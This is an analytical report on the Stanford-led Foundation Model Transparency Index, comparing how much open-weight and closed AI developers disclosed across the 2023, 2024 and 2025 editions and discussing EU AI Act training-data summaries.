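# What the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows about open and closed AI developers

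## How the index scores a developer

A foundation model, such as GPT-4 or Llama, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people adapt to many uses. Training one takes so much data and computation that only a small number of companies build the prominent models. Adapting one usually takes far less, so thousands of businesses depend on those companies' models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the companies tell the public about their models and practices. A team led from Stanford University has published it three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. For each edition, the team answers 100 yes-or-no questions about the disclosures of every company it covers, with each question worth one point.

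### Weights, release and disclosure

Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and modify the model. Everyone else can use it only through a service the developer controls, if there is one.

Developers can choose among several degrees of openness. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adopts researcher Irene Solaiman's gradient of release. At the closed end, the company keeps the model in house, as Google did with Chinchilla. The next steps are gradual rollout to selected testers, access through a website or app, and access through an API, which lets other people's software send the model queries and receive its answers. OpenAI offered GPT-4 through an API. Meta went further with Llama 2 and let people download the weights. At the open end, the developer also publishes the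 training data, as the research group EleutherAI did when it released both its Neo-X model and the Pile, the dataset behind it. A fully open model, in the usual sense, comes with its weights, its training code, and either the training data or enough information to reproduce that data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transparency from openness, although people often use the words interchangeably. In the index, transparency means public access to information, and openness means public access to at least the model's weights. A company can release its weights without disclosing where the training data came from, and a company that keeps its weights private can still publish its energy use, risk tests and training costs.

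### Who runs the index, and why

The index's founders came from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and Institute for Human-Centered AI, the MIT Media Lab, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, according to the project's page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025). A board of five outside advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, comments on the index's design.

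Bommasani and colleagues argue that social media platforms concealed how they moderated content and shared user data, that serious harm followed, and that foundation models were following the same pattern. They point to the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its dataset. Their remedy is an index, a method borrowed from the social sciences. Like the United Nations' Human Development Index, it breaks a vague concept into many small, answerable questions and adds up the answers. They want the ranking to push companies to disclose more, as well as to measure how transparent they are.

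Wan and colleagues disclose that the team has ties to the industry it grades. CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, two of the companies in the index. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores. The team states that the institutional ties did not affect the results. It also publishes its reason for every point it gives or withholds, so readers can check the scoring themselves.

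### From questions to a total

The index scores developers on 100 indicators in three domains. In the 2025 edition, 34 upstream indicators cover the data, labour, computation, energy and money that went into the model. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, including its architecture, capabilities and risk tests. The other 36, called downstream indicators, cover the model's use and effects, from usage policies to government contracts. Each indicator has a short question, notes on what satisfies it and, since 2025, a sample answer. All indicators carry equal weight, so a whistleblower policy earns as much as a full account of the model's carbon emissions. Critics dispute some of these choices.

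The team picked the first ten companies itself, for their influence and for variety in release strategy, type of model and market position. For the second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), it approached 19 companies and scored the 14 that agreed. In 2025 it approached 23, and only seven agreed. It then added six that had not agreed, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, because of their importance in the field. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined and were not scored. One company said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

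The index scores each company on a single flagship model. Since 2024, the guidance has been to choose that model by weighing the resources the company spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. The choice matters because a company may share information about one model but not another.

The team has changed how it gathers information with every edition. In 2023 the researchers searched for information the companies had made public by 15 September. In 2024 they asked each company for a transparency report covering all 100 indicators, so they no longer had to do an open-ended search or worry that they had overlooked something. Companies could also release new information in the report, and they did so on 16.6 indicators on average.

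The 2025 edition mixes the two methods. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched alongside the researchers. Wan and colleagues found that, on average, it turned up extra material on 13 indicators per company and missed material on eight. It also returned irrelevant passages, so people reviewed everything it retrieved. Scores differ greatly depending on who writes the report.

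Two researchers then mark every indicator for every company, independently, with a 0 or a 1. They agreed on 85.2% of these decisions in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, and resolved the rest by discussion. Raw agreement of this kind flatters the scorers a little, since two people answering yes or no will often coincide by luck. For 2023 the team also gave Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this:

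κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.67, which conventionally counts as substantial agreement. It implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55% of the decisions. In 2025, the two scorers initially differed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, or between ten and eleven per company. They settled these through discussion, but a gap of two or three points between companies is still weak evidence that one is more transparent than the other.

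Companies see their scores before publication. In 2023 they had two weeks to respond, and eight of the ten contested scores, averaging 8.75 challenges and a gain of 1.25 points each. By 2025 this stage had become a long exchange of emails and meetings, in which companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Total scores rose by 9.71 points on average, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. The team then finalizes the scores and adds them up to a total out of 100.

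### One indicator from start to finish

Indicator 16 in the 2025 edition, "data size", covers whether the developer discloses how much data it used to build the model. To earn the point, a company must give the size in suitable units, accurate to one significant figure, with separate figures for text, images and other types of data. The figures must exclude data the company collected but did not use in training.

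The index gives a developer a point for disclosing the size of its training data, regardless of how large or good the dataset is. IBM, whose flagship model was Granite 3.3, says in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* that it trained its recent Granite models on 12 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) each. The scorers gave IBM the point, noting that it had clearly tied the sizes to specific models. An earlier Granite model, trained on 2.5 trillion tokens according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), earned the same point in the previous edition.

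The marking can be strict, and a developer can score zero for an incomplete answer as well as for no answer. The first indicator, "data acquisition methods", requires a developer to say which of seven methods it uses to obtain data, such as crawling the web, licensing data or generating it with other models. IBM named four and got the point. For DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, the index team found statements about web pages, e-books and licensed data, but still gave zero. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* explains that the company had not separated its own crawling from existing public datasets, nor fully explained what data it added in turning an earlier model into R1. OpenAI, which answered for itself, mentioned public information from the internet, material from partners, and contributions from users and trainers, but it also scored zero, according to Stanford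 CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

A company's total is not a simple count of facts about how it built its model, because the index also awards points when a company says that a question doesn't apply or that a contract forbids it to answer. IBM earned five of its points on data by stating that it trains on no customer usage data and commissioned no new data from human workers, so the questions about notice, instructions and pay did not apply. It earned another by saying that a contract forbade it to disclose the terms of one licensing deal. Both rules are reasonable, since the reader still learns something.

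### Why the three editions do not line up

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Scorer agreement | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Index team's search of public material | 85.2% | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 85.3% | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 reports by companies, 6 by the index team | 89.4% | 40.69 |

The last column rises and then falls sharply, but only the rise compares scores on the same 100 questions. Even there, the method changed, because companies in 2024 could earn points by publishing new information in their reports, which the 2023 method did not allow.

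The fall in scores is much harder to interpret, because the team rewrote most of the indicators. Only nine stayed the same in 2025. Another 36 were modified, split or merged from old ones, and 55 were new, on subjects such as synthetic data and the overlap between a model's training data and the tests used to evaluate it. Some changes made points harder to earn. A company could once satisfy an indicator on capabilities with an answer as vague as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically worked on in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, where they once had to name them all, and a company that lacks its energy figures can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has them. The totals don't show the net effect of these changes.

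Wan and colleagues describe the drop as a decline in transparency, though they concede that different indicators, companies and reporting methods may all have contributed to it. Better evidence than the average score is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and then stopped naming one.

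### Who counts as open, and who is missing

The team classes a developer as open if the public can download the weights of its flagship model, and as closed if not. OpenAI counted as closed in 2023 because of GPT-4, even though it had released the weights of its speech model Whisper. The rule also doesn't distinguish degrees of openness, so Llama 2, which was released without its training data, is in the same class as models released with theirs.

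By this rule, three of the ten developers were open in 2023, six of 14 in 2024 and five of 13 in 2025. A developer can move between the open and closed groups when its flagship model changes. Mistral was open in 2024 with Mistral 7B and closed in 2025 with Medium 3, while AI21 Labs and IBM moved from closed to open. A shift in the open developers' average between editions may therefore reflect which developers are in the group more than any change in their practices. The 2025 index also includes an "open weights" indicator that awards a point for the release itself, so every open developer starts one point ahead.

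The 2025 edition excludes non-profit and academic developers, on the ground that their practices differ from those of for-profit companies. This leaves out the makers of some of the most fully documented models, such as EleutherAI, which publishes its weights and data. Earlier editions included a little of this work indirectly. Hugging Face came second in 2023 for BLOOMZ, a product of BigScience, a research collaboration the company had led. In 2024, StarCoder, a joint effort of Hugging Face, the software company ServiceNow and the open scientific collaboration BigCode, came first with 85 points. The 2025 edition includes no such collaboration. Its open developers are AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta.

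## Evidence that open developers disclose more

Open developers have scored higher on average in all three editions of the index. They led by 20 points in 2023, by less than two in 2024 and by 15 in 2025. Most of the lead comes from the upstream domain, which covers how companies build their models. The two groups have always had similar scores in the downstream domain.

| Edition | Developers (open, closed) | Overall score (open v closed) | Upstream | Model | Downstream |
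|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3, 7 | 51 v 31 | 53% v 9% | 51% v 39% | 49% v 43% |
| 2024 | 6, 8 | 59 v 57 | Open median 3 points higher | Not published | Medians equal |
| 2025 | 5, 8 | 50 v 35 | About 43% v 17% | 58% v 38% | About 50% each |

Stanford CRFM published the domain averages for 2023. For 2024, the index team published only the differences between the groups' median (middle) scores. The remaining averages are calculated from individual companies' scores, and two of the 2025 figures are approximate because the team did not publish every subdomain score. In July 2026, Stanford CRFM still listed the December 2025 edition as its latest.

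An open developer has also ranked first in every edition of the index: Meta in 2023, the StarCoder group in 2024 and IBM in 2025. The lowest scorer in 2024 was Adept, a startup with an open model, so Wan and colleagues are wrong to say that a closed developer has always come last.

### The wide gap of 2023

In the first edition, the three open developers averaged 51.3 and the seven closed developers averaged 30.9. Meta scored 54, Hugging Face 53 (a score that critics dispute) and Stability AI 47. The closed developers ranged from OpenAI at 48 to Amazon at 12.

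Open developers averaged 53% on the 32 upstream indicators, or about 17 points, while closed developers averaged 9%, or about three. This difference accounts for 14 of the 20 points between the groups. The model domain adds four and the downstream domain two. The upstream gap is similar when measured by medians, at 50% to 9%, but open developers' lead in the model domain shrinks to 48% against 45%. A few closed developers with very low scores produced much of the average lead in that domain.

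Hugging Face and Stability AI had released training data as well as weights, which helps explain why the open group earned 67% of the points for access to data and the closed group earned none. But the open group also led in every other upstream subdomain, including training methods (92% to 29%) and steps to protect privacy and copyright in the data (67% to 7%).

Stanford CRFM also compared the two groups on each indicator. On 28 indicators, 18 of them upstream, the median open developer earned a point that the median closed developer missed. The reverse was true on only six, none of them upstream. The medians matched on the other 66, mostly because neither group disclosed the information.

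For every pair of companies, the team calculated the share of indicators on which both had the same score. Every pair below 60% consisted of an open developer and a closed one. So release policy did separate the ten companies in 2023, though only three of them were open. The team warned against extending the result to open developers in general because it had picked some of the best-resourced developers of both kinds.

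### Why the gap narrowed in 2024

In the second edition, open developers had a mean score of 58.8 and closed developers 57.3. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports medians instead, and the open median was 5.5 points higher. The gap between the means is smaller because Adept's score of 33 lowers the open mean, while two closed developers with 75 points each raise the closed mean.

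Newcomers account for most of the narrowing. Among the eight developers in both editions, the open developers' lead fell only from 19 points to 15. But the three new open developers (Adept, Microsoft and Mistral) averaged 50, while the three new closed ones (IBM, the German startup Aleph Alpha, and Writer, an American company that sells to businesses) averaged 65. Two closed developers with below-average scores, Cohere and Inflection, had also dropped out. Aleph Alpha's classification as closed was borderline, since it let some customers hold the weights on their own premises.

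The new reporting method also helped closed companies that were willing to disclose information. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, all closed that year, Bommasani and colleagues found that newly public information accounted for about half their points. Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of energy. Aleph Alpha said all its data workers were its own employees in Germany. AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 points to 75 without releasing its model's weights.

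A closed developer can evidently disclose a great deal about how it built a model, but the median open developer still scored three points higher upstream than the median closed one. Upstream scores varied widely among open developers. The StarCoder group earned all 32 points, and Adept earned one.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that members of the AI Alliance, which often argues for releasing weights, outscored the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, by a median of 12 points. This is weaker evidence that open developers disclose more, because IBM, an AI Alliance member, had a closed flagship model that year, and Microsoft, a founding member of the Forum, had an open one.

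### The 2025 scores

The open lead widened again in 2025, under the revised indicators.

| Developer | Flagship model | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 35 |
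| DeepSeek | R1 | Open | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | 18 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Closed | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 |

The five open developers have 250 points between them, a mean of 50.0. The eight closed developers have 279, a mean of 34.9. (Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 points in one passage and 46 in another, and Meta either 28 or 31. Only the higher figures fit the published average of 40.69.)

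About nine of the 15 points between the groups come from the upstream domain and six from the model domain. Wan and colleagues report that the open group also leads downstream, but by so little that it hardly affects the total. The company scores for the 15 larger subdomains give these averages:

| Subdomain | Indicators | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | | | |
| Data acquisition | 12 | 52% | 18% |
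| Data properties | 5 | 32% | 5% |
| Compute | 9 | 40% | 17% |
| **Model** | | | |
| Model information | 4 | 80% | 12.5% |
| Model access | 4 | 60% | 28% |
| Capabilities | 4 | 60% | 28% |
| Risks | 5 | 40% | 28% |
| Model mitigations | 5 | 32% | 40% |
| Release | 8 | 73% | 67% |
| **Downstream** | | | |
| Usage data | 5 | 20% | 28% |
| Impact | 7 | 34% | 25% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 7 | 40% | 45% |
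| Model behaviour policy | 4 | 80% | 59% |
| Acceptable use policy | 5 | 64% | 73% |
| Downstream mitigations | 5 | 64% | 83% |

### What the released files reveal

The widest gap is in model information. Its four indicators cover the model's basic properties (such as size), a detailed description of its architecture, any earlier models from which the developer derived it, and the time and computation it needs for a specified task on specified hardware. IBM earned all four points and the other open developers three each, for a total of 16 out of 20. Among the closed developers, Writer earned three, Anthropic one and the other six none, for a total of four out of 32.

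Part of this lead follows directly from releasing the model's weights. A weights file consists of labelled tables of numbers. Counting the numbers gives the model's size, and the tables' labels and dimensions reveal much of its architecture, which people need to know to run it. A company that has published the file gains little by withholding what anyone can read from it. All five open developers described their architecture in detail, and no closed developer did. Running times, however, are not in the file and have to be measured. The open lead almost disappears on that indicator, where IBM was the only open developer to earn the point and Writer was the only closed one.

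Releasing a model's weights does not automatically earn a developer points for disclosing details such as the model's size. According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), only two of the ten companies disclosed the size of their model, so at least one of the three open developers missed that point even though its weights were public.

In 2025, model information accounted for 2.7 points of the open group's 15-point lead, and the "open weights" indicator accounted for another point. Together they make up about a quarter of the lead.

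### Data and computation

The upstream scores are better evidence that open developers choose to tell the public more, because releasing a model's weights does not reveal how much data the developer used or how much energy the training took. In 2025, four of the five open developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) disclosed the size of their training data. Of the eight closed developers, only Writer did. DeepSeek also disclosed how long its final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided the hardware, and how the company divided its computing power among teams. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero on compute.

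IBM earned every upstream point, which raised the open group's averages considerably, but some open developers disclosed very little. Most companies in both groups disclosed nothing about their environmental impact. The exceptions were IBM, Meta and Writer.

Closed developers cite competition and security as reasons for not disclosing more. Google told the index team that an exact figure for training computation, combined with other details, could help competitors and malicious actors work out its methods. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. A company that sells exclusive access to a model probably has more to lose by explaining how to build one than a company that has already given its model away. That would explain the upstream gap, though the index does not test this. Copyright lawsuits give both open and closed developers a reason to keep quiet about their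 data.

### Use and effects

In *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, a 2023 post on the first results, the index team reported no substantive difference between open and closed developers on downstream indicators, although it wrote that closed developers should in theory score much higher. A company that hosts its own model receives every query, so it can count its users, classify their requests and suspend people who break its rules. A company that releases weights often doesn't receive the queries, because other people run the model on their own computers.

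Open developers had a slightly higher average downstream score than closed developers in 2023, 49% to 43%, but most of that gap came from Amazon, which scored only 17%. Without Amazon, the closed average rises to 47%. Amazon had no public interface for its model by the cut-off date, so it could not earn the points for what users see there. OpenAI had the highest downstream score, 60%.

Closed developers showed the expected advantage on one indicator. Five of the seven disclosed a way of monitoring how people used their models, and no open developer did. But all three open developers, and no closed ones, earned a point for downstream applications, because Hugging Face's website lists public demonstrations that use the open developers' models. Stanford CRFM admits that it scored this generously and that the listings are a poor guide to how many applications exist. Neither group disclosed which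 market sectors or how many people the models affected, or where the users were, although closed developers were better placed to collect this information.

By 2025, closed developers led in four of the six downstream subdomains in the table. Their largest lead was on downstream mitigations, which include protections against attacks on products that use the model. They also led on acceptable use policies, usage data and post-deployment monitoring, which covers bug bounties and the reporting of misuse. Companies handle most of these matters as part of running a service. The leads were modest, and on monitoring it was only a third of a point out of seven. Open developers scored higher on impact and on policies for how the model should behave.

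Closed developers also score higher for disclosing mitigations built into the model, by 40% to 32%. They led in 2024 too, when Bommasani and colleagues found that open developers often missed these points because they had applied no mitigations and did not say so.

Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that its developer will disclose usage data, although this is the subdomain where hosting should help most. Anthropic published findings from a million consumer conversations with Claude and earned 60% of the points, but Google, Mistral and xAI, which also host their models, earned none. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned none either. IBM earned 80%, although it said it lacked information on usage from the businesses that deploy its models. Such an answer can earn points under the 2025 rules.

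## Evidence that released weights do not ensure disclosure

The five open developers averaged 50 in 2025, but their scores varied widely. IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) scored far above DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). Among the closed developers, Writer (72) outscored every open developer except IBM. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, also closed, outscored DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.

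Wan and colleagues report the average scores on each side of this split as 81 and 30 in one passage and as 82.5 and 25.3 in another. The published scores average 80.5 for IBM and AI21 Labs and 29.7 for the other three. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by four of the index's authors, says people should be cautious about assuming that a company that releases weights will be transparent in other ways.

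Release policy also separates the companies less clearly than it did in 2023. In 2025, Alibaba and IBM, both open, had the same score on only 31 of the 100 indicators. Alibaba and xAI, which is closed, matched on 84, largely because neither disclosed much. IBM's closest match was Writer, with the same score on 73.

### What only IBM disclosed

Wan and colleagues count six indicators on which only IBM earned the point. These include naming the companies that license data to IBM, releasing code that lets outsiders train and run the model, and publishing a risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce. Stanford HAI adds that only IBM described its training data well enough for researchers to replicate it, and only IBM gave an outside body access to the data.

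In its answers to Stanford CRFM, IBM names OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, IEEE and Scale as its four data licensors. It estimates that 80% of its documents, excluding code, are in English, and that 40% of all documents concern finance and business. Schellman, an audit firm, had direct access to the data while certifying IBM's management of AI. IBM estimates that the final training run of one Granite 3.0 model took 5.66 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and that the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took about nine times that. IBM does not release the data itself, citing licence restrictions, so even a perfect upstream score does not mean that outsiders can get the complete dataset.

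Meta also wrote its own report, but answered "Not disclosed" to 14 of the 20 questions on training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*. Meta earned five points for disclosures such as naming its web crawler, listing Facebook and Instagram as sources, and giving the amount of data. It did not name any public dataset or licensor, explain how it filtered the data, or say what share was in each language.

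A few of Meta's zero scores make it look more secretive than it was. The scorers gave it no point for energy use because it reported power in watts and not total energy. But Meta also reported 7.38 million hours of processor time at 700 watts per processor, so a reader can calculate the total, about 5,200 megawatt-hours. Its answers on data seldom include enough information to work out what is missing.

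### Testing the 15-point gap

With only 13 companies, one unusual score can change an average substantially. The figures below are new calculations from the published totals, not results from Wan and colleagues' paper.

| Comparison | Open | Closed | Open lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all 13 companies | 50.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 |
| Median, all 13 companies | 32 | 37 | −5 |
| Mean without IBM | 38.8 | 34.9 | 3.9 |
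| Mean without IBM and Writer | 38.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |

Closed developers have the higher median score. Leaving out IBM cuts the open developers' lead in mean score to about four points, but this is a harsh test because it removes the best scorer from only one side. Leaving out Writer as well brings the lead back to nine points.

Chance could also produce a gap of this size fairly easily. Suppose someone ignored the weights, picked five of the 13 companies at random and called them "open". The number of possible choices is

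13! / (5! × 8!) = 1,287

The actual open developers scored 250 points in total. Of the 1,287 possible groups, 199 (15%) scored at least as many. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as more than luck only when this figure is below 5%. The index team did not choose its companies at random, so the 15% is only a rough guide, but it gives little reason to think the difference in total scores reflects more than luck.

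The open developers' upstream lead depends less on IBM. Excluding IBM lowers their upstream average from about 43% to just under 30%, still well above the closed developers' 17%.

### Business customers and self-written reports

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, all sell their models mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers demand more information, because a company that builds a model into its own product takes on the model's risks. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* fits this explanation, describing transparency as one of the model's original selling points.

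These three companies also wrote their own transparency reports. Companies that did so averaged 54 points, against 25 for those whose reports the index team compiled. Splitting the companies by customer and by report author gives these means, also calculated from the published scores:

| Companies | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly business customers (4) | 80.5 | 55.5 |
| All others (9) | 29.7 | 28.0 |
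| Wrote their own report (7) | 64.0 | 46.8 |
| Index team compiled the report (6) | 29.0 | 23.0 |

Outside the business-focused companies, open developers have almost no lead over closed ones. Among the business-focused companies the lead is 25 points, but that compares only two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, with two closed ones, Writer and Amazon, which is too few to support a general conclusion. Having business customers does not guarantee disclosure either. Amazon scored only 39, and one company that refused to take part told the index team that this kind of transparency did not suit firms that serve businesses.

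Self-written reports score higher partly because companies can add new information to them. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. But companies that are already more transparent may also be more willing to write a report. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that require already public evidence, such as a public log of changes to the model. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, so the first group was already somewhat more transparent, though by much less than the total scores suggest.

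Whether a developer wrote its own report explains little of the open developers' lead, because three of the five open developers and four of the eight closed ones did so. If authorship alone determined the scores, the open developers would lead by about three points, compared with about six if having business customers alone determined them. These two influences overlap too much to be separated with data from only 13 companies.

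### Meta and Mistral

Meta's record shows most clearly that disclosure can fall while weights stay public. Its flagship's weights were public in all three editions of the index, and it scored 54, then 60, then 31. The new indicators probably account for some of the fall, but Meta also stopped publishing some information it used to publish. It released no technical report for Llama 4. It described the kinds of harmful request Llama 2 should not fulfil, but gave no such list for Llama 4. In 2024 it said it had trained its flagship on 16,000 Nvidia chips, and in 2025 it gave only the type of chip.

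Mistral scored 55 in 2024 with an open flagship and 18 in 2025 with a closed one, losing all 15 of its upstream points. This drop seems to link open weights with disclosure, but the switch to a closed model may not be the main reason for it, because Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and did not in 2025.

Later releases make it harder to label developers as open or closed. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Mistral Large 3 among models with public weights, so Mistral could count as open again in a future edition. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS in August 2025, after the index team had chosen the closed o3 as the company's flagship. Meta published another model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, links to Meta's developer documentation for the model but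 not to a download. If the index team next scores a Muse model whose weights are private, Meta will count as closed.

### An audit of 41 releases

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) is a larger study that covers many of the models the 2025 index left out, including those of non-profit and academic developers. It examines 41 releases from 17 model families, all with public weights. It applies 24 of the 2025 index's indicators to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. ChatGPT drafted the scores from technical reports and other official documents, and both authors then checked them all.

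The 27 releases that included weights but little else met 5.19 of the 24 requirements on average, and none met more than ten. Developers gave the size of the training data for 23 of these releases, but they adequately explained how they had obtained the data for only five and named the main public datasets for only one. The 14 fully open releases met 16.07 requirements on average, and none met fewer than 14.

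Islam and Zaman warn that this comparison is partly circular, because some indicators give points for the same things that make a release fully open. All 14 fully open releases received the points for training code and replicable data, and none of the other 27 did. Without those two indicators, the fully open releases still average 14.07 out of 22 and the others 5.19, but published code also makes it easier to earn other points, such as those for describing how the developer processed its data. The low average for the 27 releases is stronger evidence that weights can come with very little documentation, because it does not depend on the comparison. The audit included no closed models, so it cannot show whether their developers disclose even less.

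Newer releases often met fewer requirements than older ones. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases, each from a single model family. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Meta's went from 10 for the first Llama to 6 for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.1. Meta named the sources of the first Llama's data and gave each one's share. It explained its data processing well for Llama 3.1 but described the data only in broad categories.

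A new release can lose points for some disclosures even when the total score stays the same. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, fully open models from the research institute Ai2, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points and lost three others, including the one for training computation.

A developer could lose a point without withdrawing a document or deliberately hiding anything, because Islam and Zaman counted earlier documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied, and older releases had had more time to accumulate documents. The sample probably makes developers look more transparent than they are, since a release normally needed a technical report to qualify, and Llama 4, which has none, is not included.

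The choice of evidence also matters. Islam and Zaman, who relied on the model's own documentation, found that Mistral 7B met only one of the 24 requirements. The same model had earned Mistral its 15 upstream points in 2024, when the index team asked different questions and Mistral answered them directly.

### Why open developers withhold data

Publishing training data creates legal risks that publishing weights largely avoids. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search a published dataset for copyrighted works or personal information, while it is harder to prove what a private dataset contains. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Zingg and colleagues add that owners of proprietary data are unlikely to let a developer publish it, so a developer that insists on full openness may have to train on worse data.

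Competition is another reason to withhold details about data. A developer that releases one model's weights may still want to keep its methods secret for the next model, and choosing and filtering data is a large part of those methods. Google also told the index team that details of its data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful material where the company is likely to collect it.

IBM faces many of the same pressures, yet it named its licensors and datasets without publishing the licensed data. It also says it removes material from websites known to share pirated content. A company that has removed such material has less to fear from naming its sources, so companies that refuse to name theirs may do so because of what is in the data as well as a general preference for secrecy.

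### The EU's training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act now requires some of this disclosure. Companies that offer general-purpose AI models, roughly the same thing as foundation models, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This includes models under open-source licences, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* gives August 2027 as the deadline for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, regulators have been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

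Far more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In March 2026 only four providers had published any, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by late 2026. Some came from closed developers, including OpenAI and Midjourney, that had disclosed almost nothing about their data in the 2025 index.

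Many of the summaries are vague. The AI Accountability Lab grades them for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In August, most earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, according to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The official template asks which websites a developer crawled, but no provider had named them. Most said they used well-known collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which version. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* says the template is also at fault, because it accepts broad ranges where exact figures would be more useful.

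Releasing weights did not guarantee a high grade in the AI Accountability Lab's later *GPAI Training Transparency* either. Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4, whose weights are public, earned a D+ for both, slightly worse than OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra (C+ and D+) and Meta's Muse Spark (C and D+).

The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none. They include GPT-OSS, IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, and Writer's Palmyra X6. The list is preliminary, and the lab has found some summaries only by accident. IBM and Writer were the two highest scorers in the 2025 index, so a company can evidently answer researchers' questions about one model in detail without publishing an easily found summary for the next.

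The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Wan and colleagues, who designed their data indicators to match the EU template, expect EU law to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. Even vague summaries may raise scores, because the index's sample answer on public datasets names Common Crawl without giving a version. The law could narrow the gap between closed and open developers, because closed developers have more upstream points left to gain.

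## The dispute over how much released weights should count

Open developers have outscored closed ones in every edition of the index, but one of the most detailed early critiques argued that it undervalued open models. Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published the critique in October 2023, the month of the first edition, on the blog of EleutherAI, the research group behind Neo-X and the Pile. They argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial service, which they considered a poor measure of how transparent a model is.

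### Models and services

The critics treat a model as a research product, which its makers create once, describe in papers so that others can reproduce it, and release under a licence. A hosted service, by contrast, may combine several models with other software and comes with terms of service. The 2023 index included questions about whether suspended users learn the reason, whether they can appeal, and whether people know they are talking to an AI system. The critics consider these questions reasonable for a company like OpenAI but meaningless for a file that anyone can download.

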